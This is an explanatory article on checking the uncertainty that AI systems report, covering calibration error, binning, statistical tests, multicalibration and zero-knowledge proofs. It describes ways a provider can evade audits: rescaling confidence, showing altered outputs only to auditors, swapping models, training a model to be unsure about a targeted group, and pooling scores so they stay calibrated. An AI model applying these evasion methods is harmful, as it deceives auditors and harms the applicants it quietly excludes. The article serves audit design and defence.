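# Calibration audits and verifiable inference as checks on the uncertainty an AI system reports

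## Reported uncertainty and the ways it can be false

Many AI systems report a probability that each answer is right. People and software act on these probabilities. For example, when the probability is low, a hospital might send a scan to a radiologist, or a program might pass a question to a larger model. The reported probability can be mistaken. The operator can also deliberately misreport it, since the people who rely on it usually don't run the system themselves. Two kinds of check address these problems. In a calibration audit, someone other than the operator compares the reported probabilities with how often the system is right. Verifiable inference provides evidence that a particular probability came from the model the operator claims to run.

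Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether an applicant will repay. For each applicant, the model outputs one probability for "repays" and one for "defaults". The larger probability determines the prediction and is also the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. If the confidence is above a threshold set by the lender, say 60%, the prediction decides the application. Otherwise the system abstains, which means it returns no decision and the file goes to a human analyst. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on such systems, Rabanser (2025) describes this deferral as a safeguard, since an applicant with an unusual profile gets a second look instead of an unjust denial.

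*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Openly refusing them would draw a regulator's attention, so the lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a convoluted review with demanding requirements until they give up. The regulator then sees few rejections, and an applicant who hears that the model was unsure has no obvious way to tell whether it really was.

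Every version of the problem involves the same three parties. The provider (here, the lender) runs the model. The user (the applicant) receives its outputs or is subject to them. The auditor (the regulator, or someone the regulator hires) tests the model.

For a classifier like the lender's, confidence comes directly from the output probabilities. It is harder to obtain for chatbots because companies that sell access to the strongest models often withhold those probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 language models on 200 unpublished questions, therefore asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Another method asks the same question many times and counts how often the answers agree.

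### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with the frequency of right answers. Formally, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(the answer is right, given that the confidence is p) = p.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe a calibrated model as one for which, of 100 predictions each made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. This condition applies to groups of cases, so it does not determine the right confidence for any one loan applicant, who will either repay or not.

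Nobody can check the equation directly. Confidence varies continuously, so in a finite sample hardly any two cases share exactly the same p. The usual way round this is to sort the cases into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of cases, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of those that the model got right, and confₘ their average confidence. Suppose the auditor holds records of 1,000 past loans, with their outcomes, and runs the lender's model on them. Such a collection of labelled cases is a reference set. With bins of width 0.2, the figures might look like this. (Confidence in the likelier of two outcomes cannot fall below 0.5, so the two lowest bins stay empty.)

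| Confidence bin | Cases | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | ECE = 0.053 |

In the top row, the model reports 55% confidence but is right for 90 of the 100 applicants, all of whom a 60% threshold turns away. They make up a tenth of the sample, so their large gap adds only 0.035 to the total. Comparing overall averages would hide the gap almost entirely, since average confidence over all 1,000 cases is 84.1% and accuracy is 85.8%. An auditor who worries about small groups can look at the largest gap in any single bin, here 0.35, which Guo and colleagues define as the maximum calibration error.

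Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on how predictions are binned. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions using five bins, and 0.176 for the same predictions using ten.

### Five ways a report can be false

A provider can easily change a model's confidence after the model has produced it, for example with a legitimate technique called temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one constant before the conversion. With raw scores of 2 for "repays" and 0 for "defaults", the confidence is 88%. Dividing both scores by 8 lowers it to 56%, below the lender's threshold, without changing the prediction. Engineers choose the constant on held-out data to make a model better calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's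 Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this cannot reduce accuracy, because the order of the answers never changes. A dishonest provider could choose the constant to suit itself, or simply report any number it likes.

The provider may also show altered outputs only to the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) studies this in fairness audits, which compare how often two groups get a favourable decision. The paper does not study confidence, but its arithmetic is relevant to any audit on a known set of cases, because a few changed answers can be enough to pass. With 200 people in each group, one changed answer moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so a provider that exceeds the permitted disparity by one percentage point needs to change only two of the 400 answers. The paper also cites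 a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

A different failure occurs when the provider runs a different model from the one it advertises, usually to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how providers could quietly substitute a cheaper model or a compressed copy of the advertised one. Calibration measurements of the advertised model are then no longer a reliable guide to the uncertainty the user sees reported. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints of unofficial resellers, each of which claimed to pass on a named commercial model, and 11 of them (45.83%) failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic responses. A match with some other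 model supports the suspicion of a swap but does not prove it, and the result covers three resellers, not the official services. A provider can also divert only a fraction of requests to the substitute, and *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single response would reveal this.

A provider that runs exactly the advertised model and reports its numbers unaltered can still cheat if it trained the model to be unsure, or sure, where it should not be. Rabanser and colleagues prove that, for a given feed-forward network, one can construct another that shifts the confidence inside a chosen region of inputs and behaves identically outside it. Their practical training method, Mirage, lowers confidence for a chosen group while keeping predictions about as accurate as before. This method is attractive to the lender because an inspection of the computation would find nothing wrong.

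Outsiders can also distort confidence through the inputs they submit. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks from underconfidence attacks, which make usable predictions look unreliable so that people disregard them. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed on image classifiers that very small changes to the inputs could make the network more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones without changing any answer. In their example, which also involves a lender, a saboteur wants as many bad loans granted as possible, and a lender who monitors only accuracy would see no change. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that defences that protect the answers do not sufficiently protect the confidence, and works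 on guarantees for calibration under such inputs.

Reported confidence can be wrong even when nobody has cheated. Guo and colleagues compared a small network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design on the same images. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest, without claiming to have established the cause, that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still improve its score by raising its confidence.

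Language models show honest miscalibration too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% each time can expect 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a small chart-reading test with 102 scored answers per model. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, ran the test alone. Average stated confidence was 97.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The OpenAI model was right 97.1% of the time and the Google model 84.3%, a difference that a user could not have seen from the stated confidence alone.

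Verifiable inference is meant to catch altered numbers and substituted models, because in both cases the user receives something other than what the advertised model would have computed. The calibration audit is meant to catch models that were trained to mislead or are miscalibrated by accident. It cannot by itself tell malice from accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further. Neither check is meant to catch an outsider who doctors an application. A proof that the model ran correctly on the doctored application is still valid, and the auditor's reference set contains no doctored applications unless the auditor adds them.

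### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

In verifiable inference, the provider has to show that a particular model did the computing, but it usually wants to keep that model secret. Cryptography supplies two tools for doing both.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes the model without revealing it. In a simple version, the provider runs the file of the model's parameters and a long random number through a hash function, a public procedure that reduces any file to a short string, and publishes the string. If the provider later changes a single parameter, the string no longer matches, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string or work back from the string to the file. Commitments can fix data as well as models. In the protocol of Godinot and colleagues, the provider labels a large set of cases before the audit and sends the auditor a digest of the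 labels, so the auditor can check that the provider has not changed them during the audit. A commitment cannot show that the provider used the committed model for anyone.

To do that, the provider needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. The idea dates from 1985, and an example makes it easier to believe. Anna has two balls, one red and one green. They look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind, so he doubts that their colours differ. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them.

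If the colours differ, Anna gets it right every time, so she can always convince Ben of the truth. This property is called completeness. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. This property, called soundness, means that a false statement passes only with a very small probability, which Ben can make smaller by asking for more rounds. The proof is also zero-knowledge, meaning that Ben learns nothing beyond the fact that the colours differ. He already knew whether he had swapped the balls, and he still doesn't know which one is red.

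In verifiable inference, the provider proves to an auditor that the model it committed to, run on a given input, produces a given output, including the reported confidence. The auditor does not see the model's parameters. An honest provider can always produce this proof, while one that ran something else almost never can. Other methods, such as secure hardware, offer weaker evidence for the same claim with less overhead.

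### What "honest" can mean

People who ask for an honest confidence may want any of three things. They may want the number they read to be the one the model's computation produced. They may want the number to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such predictions come true. Or they may want it to use all the information the model has about the case.

These come apart in practice. The lender who trained a model to be unsure about certain applicants reports numbers that are entirely faithful to the computation and badly out of line with the world. Temperature scaling, used as intended, does the reverse: it departs from the model's raw output in order to match the frequencies better. (The conflict disappears if the provider counts the scaling step as part of the model it commits to, so a good deal depends on what exactly the commitment covers.)

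A reported confidence can also be faithful and calibrated and still be almost uninformative. Pavlovic describes a classifier that is shown ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. Its ECE is zero. Similarly, if 80% of a lender's applicants repay, a model that reports "repays, 80%" for each of them is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one applicant from another. Suppose the model could split the applicants into two halves, with repayment rates of 95% and 65%. Reporting those rates also gives an ECE of zero, but the expected Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.1375. ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score to ECE because it is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the reported number is the true probability.

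Recalibration does not repair the loss. Rabanser shows that the usual methods, which change the scores but keep their order, cannot correct a model that ranks a risky applicant above a safe one. They also cannot separate applicants who all have the same score. An auditor can compute the Brier score of 0.16 from the identical 80s and the repayment records, but cannot tell from them that the model could have scored 0.1375.

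## How a calibration audit tests reported confidence

In a calibration audit, the auditor chooses a population, draws a sample of cases from it, labels each case with the true answer, and collects the model's prediction and confidence for each. The auditor then computes the ECE, as in the lender's table, and compares it with a tolerance. The auditor has to choose the bins and the tolerance before seeing the outcomes, because someone who chose them afterward could reach almost any verdict.

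### Choosing and labelling the reference set

The audit's verdict covers only the population the auditor chooses to test. The lender's records show who repaid among the people it lent to, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. A regulator worries most about those applicants, so the auditor needs outcomes for them from another source, such as their loans from other lenders. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues require a reference set that covers the region where they suspect tampering.

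The cases should also be independent, or the sample contains less information than its size suggests. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, point out that answers to the same prompt often share the same mistake, so they count prompts rather than answers as the units of the sample. Hospital data raise the same problem, because patients of one hospital resemble each other. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, handle it by computing an effective number of hospitals, which is the square of the total number of cases divided by the sum of the squared numbers per hospital. They test a group only if its effective number is at least 10. If 91 of 100 patients come from one hospital and the other nine each come from a different one, the effective number is about 1.2, although there are 10 hospitals.

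Auditors must choose which outcome to label as the truth. Modenesi and colleagues cite the well-known case of an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its score was roughly calibrated for future medical costs in both Black and white patients. But Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the score understated how much care Black patients needed. An audit that used costs as its labels would have passed the algorithm.

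The auditor needs labels showing which answers are right, however much access to the model the provider grants. Two populations can have identical inputs, answers and confidences and differ only in which answers are right. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves formally that a method without labels must return the same estimate for both. This also applies to an auditor who asks a second AI model to grade the answers and never checks its grades.

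### How binning distorts the result

In the lender's table, the 300 applicants in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 showed no gap. Suppose that 150 of them had a confidence of 65% and the model was right for 86%, while the other 150 had a confidence of 79% and it was right for only 58%. The model is then underconfident by 21 percentage points for the first group and overconfident by 21 points for the second, so the errors cancel within the bin. If the auditor splits the bin at 0.7, the ECE rises from 0.053 to 0.116.

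In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that averaging within bins can never raise the measured calibration error, only lower it. They also prove that if a model's confidence varies continuously, then for any choice of bins there is a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an experiment, they recalibrated an image classifier and tested it on 25,000 images. Its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with the customary 15 bins, but was at least twice that with finer bins.

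Using very many bins creates the opposite problem, because it can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. If such a model reports 80% confidence for ten cases, it gets exactly eight right only 30% of the time. Otherwise there is a gap, and since the ECE adds up absolute values, a shortfall in one bin never offsets a surplus in another. For 1,000 cases with confidence near 80%, the model's measured ECE averages about 0.03 with ten bins of 100 cases and about 0.10 with 100 bins of ten, even though its true ECE is zero.

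This upward bias affects the ordinary ECE formula, called the plug-in estimate because it puts the observed averages in place of the unknown true ones. For the squared version of the error, Kumar and colleagues calculate that each bin adds a bias of about 1/n, where n is the total number of cases, so B bins add about B/n. Meteorologists had already found a correction, which subtracts from each squared gap an estimate of the part due to chance:

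(confₘ − accₘ)² − accₘ(1 − accₘ) / (nₘ − 1)

Kumar and colleagues prove that with this correction, the number of cases required grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins. For the ECE, which uses absolute gaps, they offer a correction that worked well in experiments, but they give no proof for it.

Bins that are too wide make a model look better calibrated than it is, and bins with too few cases make it look worse. Bins of equal width leave some nearly empty when most confidences are high, as they are for many language models. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid this, and the guarantees of Kumar and colleagues depend on bins that are roughly balanced. But balanced bins can hide a small group's miscalibration. If the auditor divided the lender's 1,000 applicants into three equal bins, the 100 applicants with the suspiciously low confidence would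 share a bin with 233 others. If the model is calibrated for those others, the gap shrinks from 0.35 to about 0.11.

A provider can avoid hidden errors by reporting only a few distinct values, such as 55%, 65% and 75%. Each value then forms its own bin, so different confidences are not averaged together. Kumar and colleagues propose a recalibration method along these lines, though it makes predictions somewhat coarser.

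### Tests with a known rate of false alarms

Even a perfectly calibrated model shows some gap between its reported confidence and its accuracy on a finite sample, so the auditor uses a hypothesis test to check whether chance alone could plausibly explain the measured gap. The test assumes the model is calibrated and rejects that assumption only if a gap at least that large would be very unlikely under it. The auditor sets the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of rejecting a calibrated model, usually at 5%.

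*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) builds such a test from a corrected squared error like the one above. The test runs with 2 bins, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, and rejects the model if the error is too large in any run. Wide bins can reveal a small error spread over a broad range of confidences, and narrow bins can reveal errors that would cancel out in wide ones. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the test divides the 5% among the runs.

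The auditor sets the cut-off for "too large" by simulation. The auditor keeps the model's confidences but replaces the real outcomes with random ones, so that an answer with 80% confidence counts as right with probability 0.8. In the simulated data, the model is therefore calibrated by construction. Lee and colleagues ran 3,000 of these simulations in their experiments and compared the real result with the simulated ones.

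A model with a lower ECE does not always do better on the test. On the same 8,000 images, the test rejected one recalibrated version of the image classifier MobileNet-v2 with an ECE of 1.69% but did not reject another with an ECE of 1.76%. Lee and colleagues conclude that noise can dominate ECE values this small, which makes a fixed ECE limit a poor criterion when the limit is close to the noise level.

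A test's power to detect miscalibration depends on assuming that the gap between confidence and accuracy is smooth, meaning that it cannot change much when confidence changes a little. Without this assumption, the gap could alternate in sign so rapidly that no finite sample would reveal it. Lee and colleagues prove that if the gap only has to be continuous, then for any sample size there are badly miscalibrated models that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will miss at least 95% of the time. Under a common form of the assumption that limits how steeply the gap can change, their formula gives 15 bins for 1,000 cases and 39 for 10,000. The smallest detectable error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of cases, so halving it takes between five and six times as many cases. Nobody can confirm the assumption from the data, but the false-alarm rate holds without it.

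*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) measures miscalibration by how much people could improve their decisions if they adjusted the reported probabilities first. An audit needs more cases as the family of adjustments it allows becomes more flexible, and for one broad, natural-looking family no finite sample is enough. Auditing becomes feasible again when the paper also restricts the kinds of losses the decisions can incur.

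Failing to reject the hypothesis that a model is calibrated does not show that it is. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it reasonable to keep using such a model until evidence against it appears. That default may suit an engineer choosing between models, but it is dangerous in a regulatory audit. With 20 cases, almost any model passes, so a provider would benefit from keeping the reference set small. A regulator can reverse the burden of proof by passing a model only if the data rule out a calibration error above the tolerance.

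### Tests that remain valid while the auditor watches

Providers update their models, and borrowers' circumstances change, so an auditor may want to keep testing. But repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If the auditor runs one each month on fresh cases with a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm in two years is 71%, even if the model stays calibrated throughout. A single test at the end can miss errors that change over time. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions err in one direction for half a year and then in the other, so the errors can cancel over the full year.

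Their solution treats the test as a series of bets against the model. They developed it for forecasts of numerical quantities, but the principle is easy to see with answers that are either right or wrong. The auditor starts with one imaginary euro. For each applicant, the auditor bets the whole sum at odds that would be fair if the reported confidence were correct. Suppose the model reports 55% and the auditor suspects that its real accuracy is about 75%. The bet multiplies the money by 0.75/0.55, or about 1.36, if the model is right, and by 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, if it is wrong. If 55% is the true probability, the expected multiplier is

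0.55 × (0.75/0.55) + 0.45 × (0.25/0.45) = 1,

so the auditor cannot expect to gain. Statisticians call each multiplier an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is calibrated.

If the model is calibrated, Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of the money ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the betting continues. The auditor can therefore check after every applicant and reject the model as soon as the total reaches 20. Ten right answers in a row at 55% confidence would bring the total to about 22. If the model is right 90% of the time, as in the lender's lowest bin, the total will typically pass 20 after about 14 applicants. The auditor can change the bets but must place each one before seeing its outcome.

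This scheme works poorly for loans because repayment takes years, and the lender makes many more predictions in the meantime. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that multiplying the results no longer controls false alarms when outcomes arrive more than one period after the forecast. One of the remedies it examines restores control but makes the test much less likely to detect a real problem. The method works better for questions whose answers someone can check immediately.

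More recent work uses betting for other purposes. *Bet on Features* (2026) deals with forecasts of quantiles, the values that an outcome should stay below with a stated probability. It lets an auditor bet that the errors depend on particular features of the cases, and classes calibration on average as the weakest requirement it can test. Dey and colleagues use bets to decide whether a recalibrated score has improved on the original. Betting adopted a score that did better on separate test data in 42.95% of 47,400 replays, compared with 15.09% for a standard confidence bound, a gain that matters because labels are expensive.

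### How many cases an audit needs

For a single bin, the calculation is short. Each case contributes its outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if not) minus its confidence. For a given confidence, this difference has only two possible values, which lie exactly 1 apart. Hoeffding's inequality then says that for n independent cases,

P(the measured gap is off by t or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

To measure the gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the auditor sets both t and the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for n. The result is ln(40)/0.005, which rounds up to 738 cases.

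If the auditor wants all of ten bins to be this accurate at the same time, each bin can use up only a tenth of the 5% error probability. That requires ln(400)/0.005, or 1,199 cases per bin and almost 12,000 in all. The requirement grows slowly with the number of bins but very quickly with the accuracy:

| Accuracy of the measured gap | Cases for one bin | Cases per bin for ten bins at once |
|---|---|---|
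| 0.10 | 185 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,199 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 7,490 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 29,958 |

These figures are cautious because Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the model's accuracy is. If the model is right about 90% of the time in a bin, the usual normal approximation gives about 140 cases instead of 738. An auditor who relies on it has far fewer cases to label but no strict guarantee.

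Wang argues that calibration gets harder to audit as models improve. If a model reports 99.9% confidence, an auditor with 1,000 cases expects one error if the report is accurate and two if the true error rate is double, and can't reliably tell these apart. Wang also estimates the smallest calibration error that auditors can detect with common benchmarks. For MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the estimate is 0.022 with all 14,042 questions but 0.084 with the 250 or so in a single subject. These estimates leave out constant factors and come from a preprint by a single independent author, which gives two different rates for how fast the difficulty grows as errors become rarer, so the general trend is more trustworthy than the numbers.

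The same arithmetic applies to the lender's audit, whose table had three occupied bins, with 100, 300 and 600 cases. If the 5% error probability is split among them, the three gaps are accurate to within 0.155, 0.089 and 0.063. The measured ECE was 0.053, but if the bins' shares in the population match those in the sample, the true binned ECE could be anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.133. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.10 who looked only at the measured value would pass the lender, although the data do not rule out an error above that tolerance.

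A justified pass is therefore a statement like this: "For applicants drawn from this population, with these bins, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is below 0.10, and the procedure behind this statement is wrong at most 5% of the time." The sample size determines how small a tolerance the auditor can certify. Because the statement is about an average, it doesn't limit the gap for any one applicant or small group.

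### Auditing groups and multicalibration

A random sample can easily miss a small group. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, the auditor needs about 73,800 random draws to get 738 members. If it makes up 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 applicants will contain none of its members about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). When the sample does include members of the group, there are usually only one or two, far too few to measure anything.

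Small groups also barely affect the ECE, as the lender's table showed, and overconfidence in one group can cancel out underconfidence in another. Dey and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, yet it is wrong every time in a group that anyone could identify in advance.

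Both problems are smaller if the auditor chooses the group beforehand and samples from it directly. A sample of 738 members is then enough to measure the group's average gap to within 0.05, however rare the group is in the population, and errors in other groups can't cancel out its own. The auditor still needs to know who belongs to the group and to obtain their outcomes.

One can extend this idea to many groups at once. In *Multicalibration* (2018), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed choosing a whole family of groups, which may overlap, and requiring calibration in each. Applied to confidence, the condition is that for every group G in the family and every value p,

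P(the answer is right, given that the confidence is p and the case belongs to G) = p,

up to a small permitted error. The family might include women, people under 30, residents of each postal district, and all combinations of these. A lender that lowered its confidence for young women in one district would violate the condition even if its figures for women, for young people and for the district all looked fine.

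The number of cases needed to check such a family depends mostly on its smallest groups. With 100 groups and ten bins in each, the auditor has 1,000 gaps to measure. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring them all to within 0.05 at once takes 2,120 cases per gap, less than three times the number for a single gap. One case can count towards several overlapping groups, which reduces the total needed. But if the smallest group is 5% of the population and its cases are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin contains only 0.5% of all cases, and filling it by random sampling takes about 424,000 draws. An auditor can reduce this number by sampling from small groups directly or by using fewer bins.

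These checks assume that someone has listed the right groups. Modenesi and colleagues use the data to find the groups instead. Their method learns from one part of the data which cases are similar in the features that predict the outcome, and groups them into "pockets". It then measures each pocket's average error on a separate part of the data, so that it never tests a pocket on the outcomes used to find it. For yes-or-no outcomes, a pocket needs at least 100 cases and at least ten expected instances of each outcome. The method reports pockets that fall short as untested, so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for good calibration. For the others, it reports which error sizes the data rule out.

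In an exploratory analysis, APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, overestimated mortality in two of the three pockets with enough data. One was a low-risk pocket containing half of the stays that had a prediction, where predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate. The moderate-risk pocket showed no error on average, but opposite errors can cancel within a pocket, as they do within a bin.

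The method also performed well in simulations in which Modenesi and colleagues planted an error for one demographic group. It located the error better than the strongest alternative grouping in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did worse than a grouping based on the model's own errors when the planted error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome. A dishonest lender could exploit this weakness by lowering its confidence for people from a district whose residents repay as reliably as everyone else. Pockets built around repayment would tend to mix those residents with other applicants, so the auditor would do better to test the district directly.

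## What a passed calibration audit leaves unproved

Testing the district directly would expose a lender that reports 55% confidence for residents it gets right 90% of the time, but not one that reports the district's true average for every resident.

### Calibrated scores that withhold information

Suppose that in one group of applicants, half repay with probability 0.95 and half with probability 0.55, and that the lender's model can tell the two halves apart. The lender's system abstains when the reported confidence is below 0.80. An honest lender reports the two probabilities, so the system decides the safer half automatically and sends the rest to an analyst. A lender that wants to keep the group out reports 0.75 for everyone. This report is perfectly calibrated because three quarters of the group repay, but it is below the threshold, so the system abstains on everyone. The model predicts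 "repays" for every applicant in both cases, so its accuracy is also the same.

Pooling differs from Mirage, the training method of Rabanser and colleagues, which pushes confidence below accuracy and so leaves a gap that an auditor can find. Pooling lowers the confidence for safe applicants and raises it for risky ones, so the average stays right, but this limits how many safe applicants the lender can refuse. For every three applicants at 0.55, the lender can pull fewer than five at 0.95 below the threshold. In a group of 100 with ten riskier members, a lender that must stay calibrated within the group could refuse at most 26 people, 16 of them safe. A calibration audit therefore gives much more protection to groups whose members nearly all repay than to mixed groups.

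In research on discrimination, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant before trial, however dangerous, while seeming to apply one rule to all: detain anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 30%. In their example, Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%. The official's algorithm uses prior arrests and similar information to assign Black defendants risks of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores that information for white defendants and assigns them all 20%. The scores are calibrated for both groups, and the rule never detains a white defendant.

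They also describe a general method, in which the official adds random noise to the favoured group's accurate scores and then fits a new model that predicts outcomes from the noisy scores. The new scores are calibrated, but they bunch around the group's average because the noise has destroyed information. Someone who sees only the scores and outcomes can't tell whether the original data were poor or somebody added noise on purpose.

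*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) connects the limits of calibration to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans based on neighbourhood. A bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, can turn down creditworthy minority applicants who live where defaults are common. Its scores remain calibrated for minority and majority applicants as long as both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood.

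### What the Brier score shows

The Brier score registers the loss that calibration misses. For the honest lender, the expected score is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.55 × 0.45, which is 0.1475. For the pooling lender it is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The difference of 0.04 is the value of the discarded information, and a standard decomposition of the score shows where it comes from:

Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

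Here pₖ is a reported probability of repayment, wₖ the share of applicants who receive it, aₖ the share of those applicants who repay, and a the share of all applicants who repay. The first sum is the squared calibration error, which *Calibeating: Beating Forecasters at Their Own Game* uses as its measure of calibration. The second sum measures informativeness, that is, how far the repayment rates behind different reports lie from the overall rate. The last term is irreducible in the sense that it depends only on the applicants, and no choice of reports changes it. (The formula is exact if each distinct report has its own bin.)

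| Report for the group | Calibration error (squared) | Informativeness | Irreducible uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.55 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1875 | 0.1475 |
| 0.75 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.55 for everyone | 0.04 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |

A calibration audit would catch only the lender in the bottom row. An auditor who also computes informativeness will find that the pooling lender's reports score zero, but so would those of an honest lender whose applicants each have a true repayment probability of 0.75. The auditor cannot distinguish these two lenders using repayment records alone.

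### Forecasters who know nothing

The pooling lender knows its applicants' average repayment rate, but in some settings a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing even the average.

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain every morning and sees every evening whether it rained. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) recounts Dawid's 1982 result that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will eventually be calibrated. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also become calibrated by using a random device to choose forecasts. This works with probability one for every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

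The random device is essential because, for any fixed forecasting rule, there is a sequence in which it rains on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50%. The rule's forecasts would be miscalibrated on that sequence. But a sequence fixed in advance cannot be tailored this way to forecasts that depend on a coin toss each morning.

One way to prove such results is to treat the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew nature's probabilities, it could pass by reporting them, because a reasonable test rarely rejects the truth. Under suitable conditions, a minimax theorem then guarantees that a player with a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies also has a single random strategy that does about as well against all of them. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about nature.

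This argument also applies to tests other than calibration, and *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) describes how far it extends. Sandroni showed in 2003 that it covers any test that ends after a fixed number of periods, uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, and is likely to pass a perfectly informed forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni later removed the need for a fixed end date. In 2008, Shmaya extended the result to infinite sequences and to all tests that are Borel functions, a class that includes practically any test an auditor could write down. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the field under the name "strategic hypothesis testing", since the forecaster knows the test and plans for it.

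Penalties for failing the test do not screen out ignorant experts. Suppose an auditor pays an expert a reward but imposes a larger penalty if the test rejects the forecasts. If an informed expert fails 5% of the time and an ignorant one can also keep the failure rate to 5%, both have the same expected payment, so any contract that attracts one also attracts the other. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) cites a 2007 proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that contracts cannot separate the two when expertise consists of knowing which model is correct.

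Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate. The forecaster must submit a complete theory in advance, including what it would predict after events that never happen. The test guarantees only that each random strategy fails on many sequences, in a topological sense of "many", which does not establish how probable those sequences are.

### Why a fixed model is different

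These theorems don't apply when an auditor tests a fixed model on randomly drawn applicants. The ignorant forecaster succeeds by adjusting its forecasts as outcomes arrive, which a lender can't do if it must submit all its confidences before the auditor reveals any repayment records. If the lender knows nothing and picks a single number at random between 0 and 1, that number has at most a 10% chance of being within 0.05 of the repayment rate in the auditor's sample.

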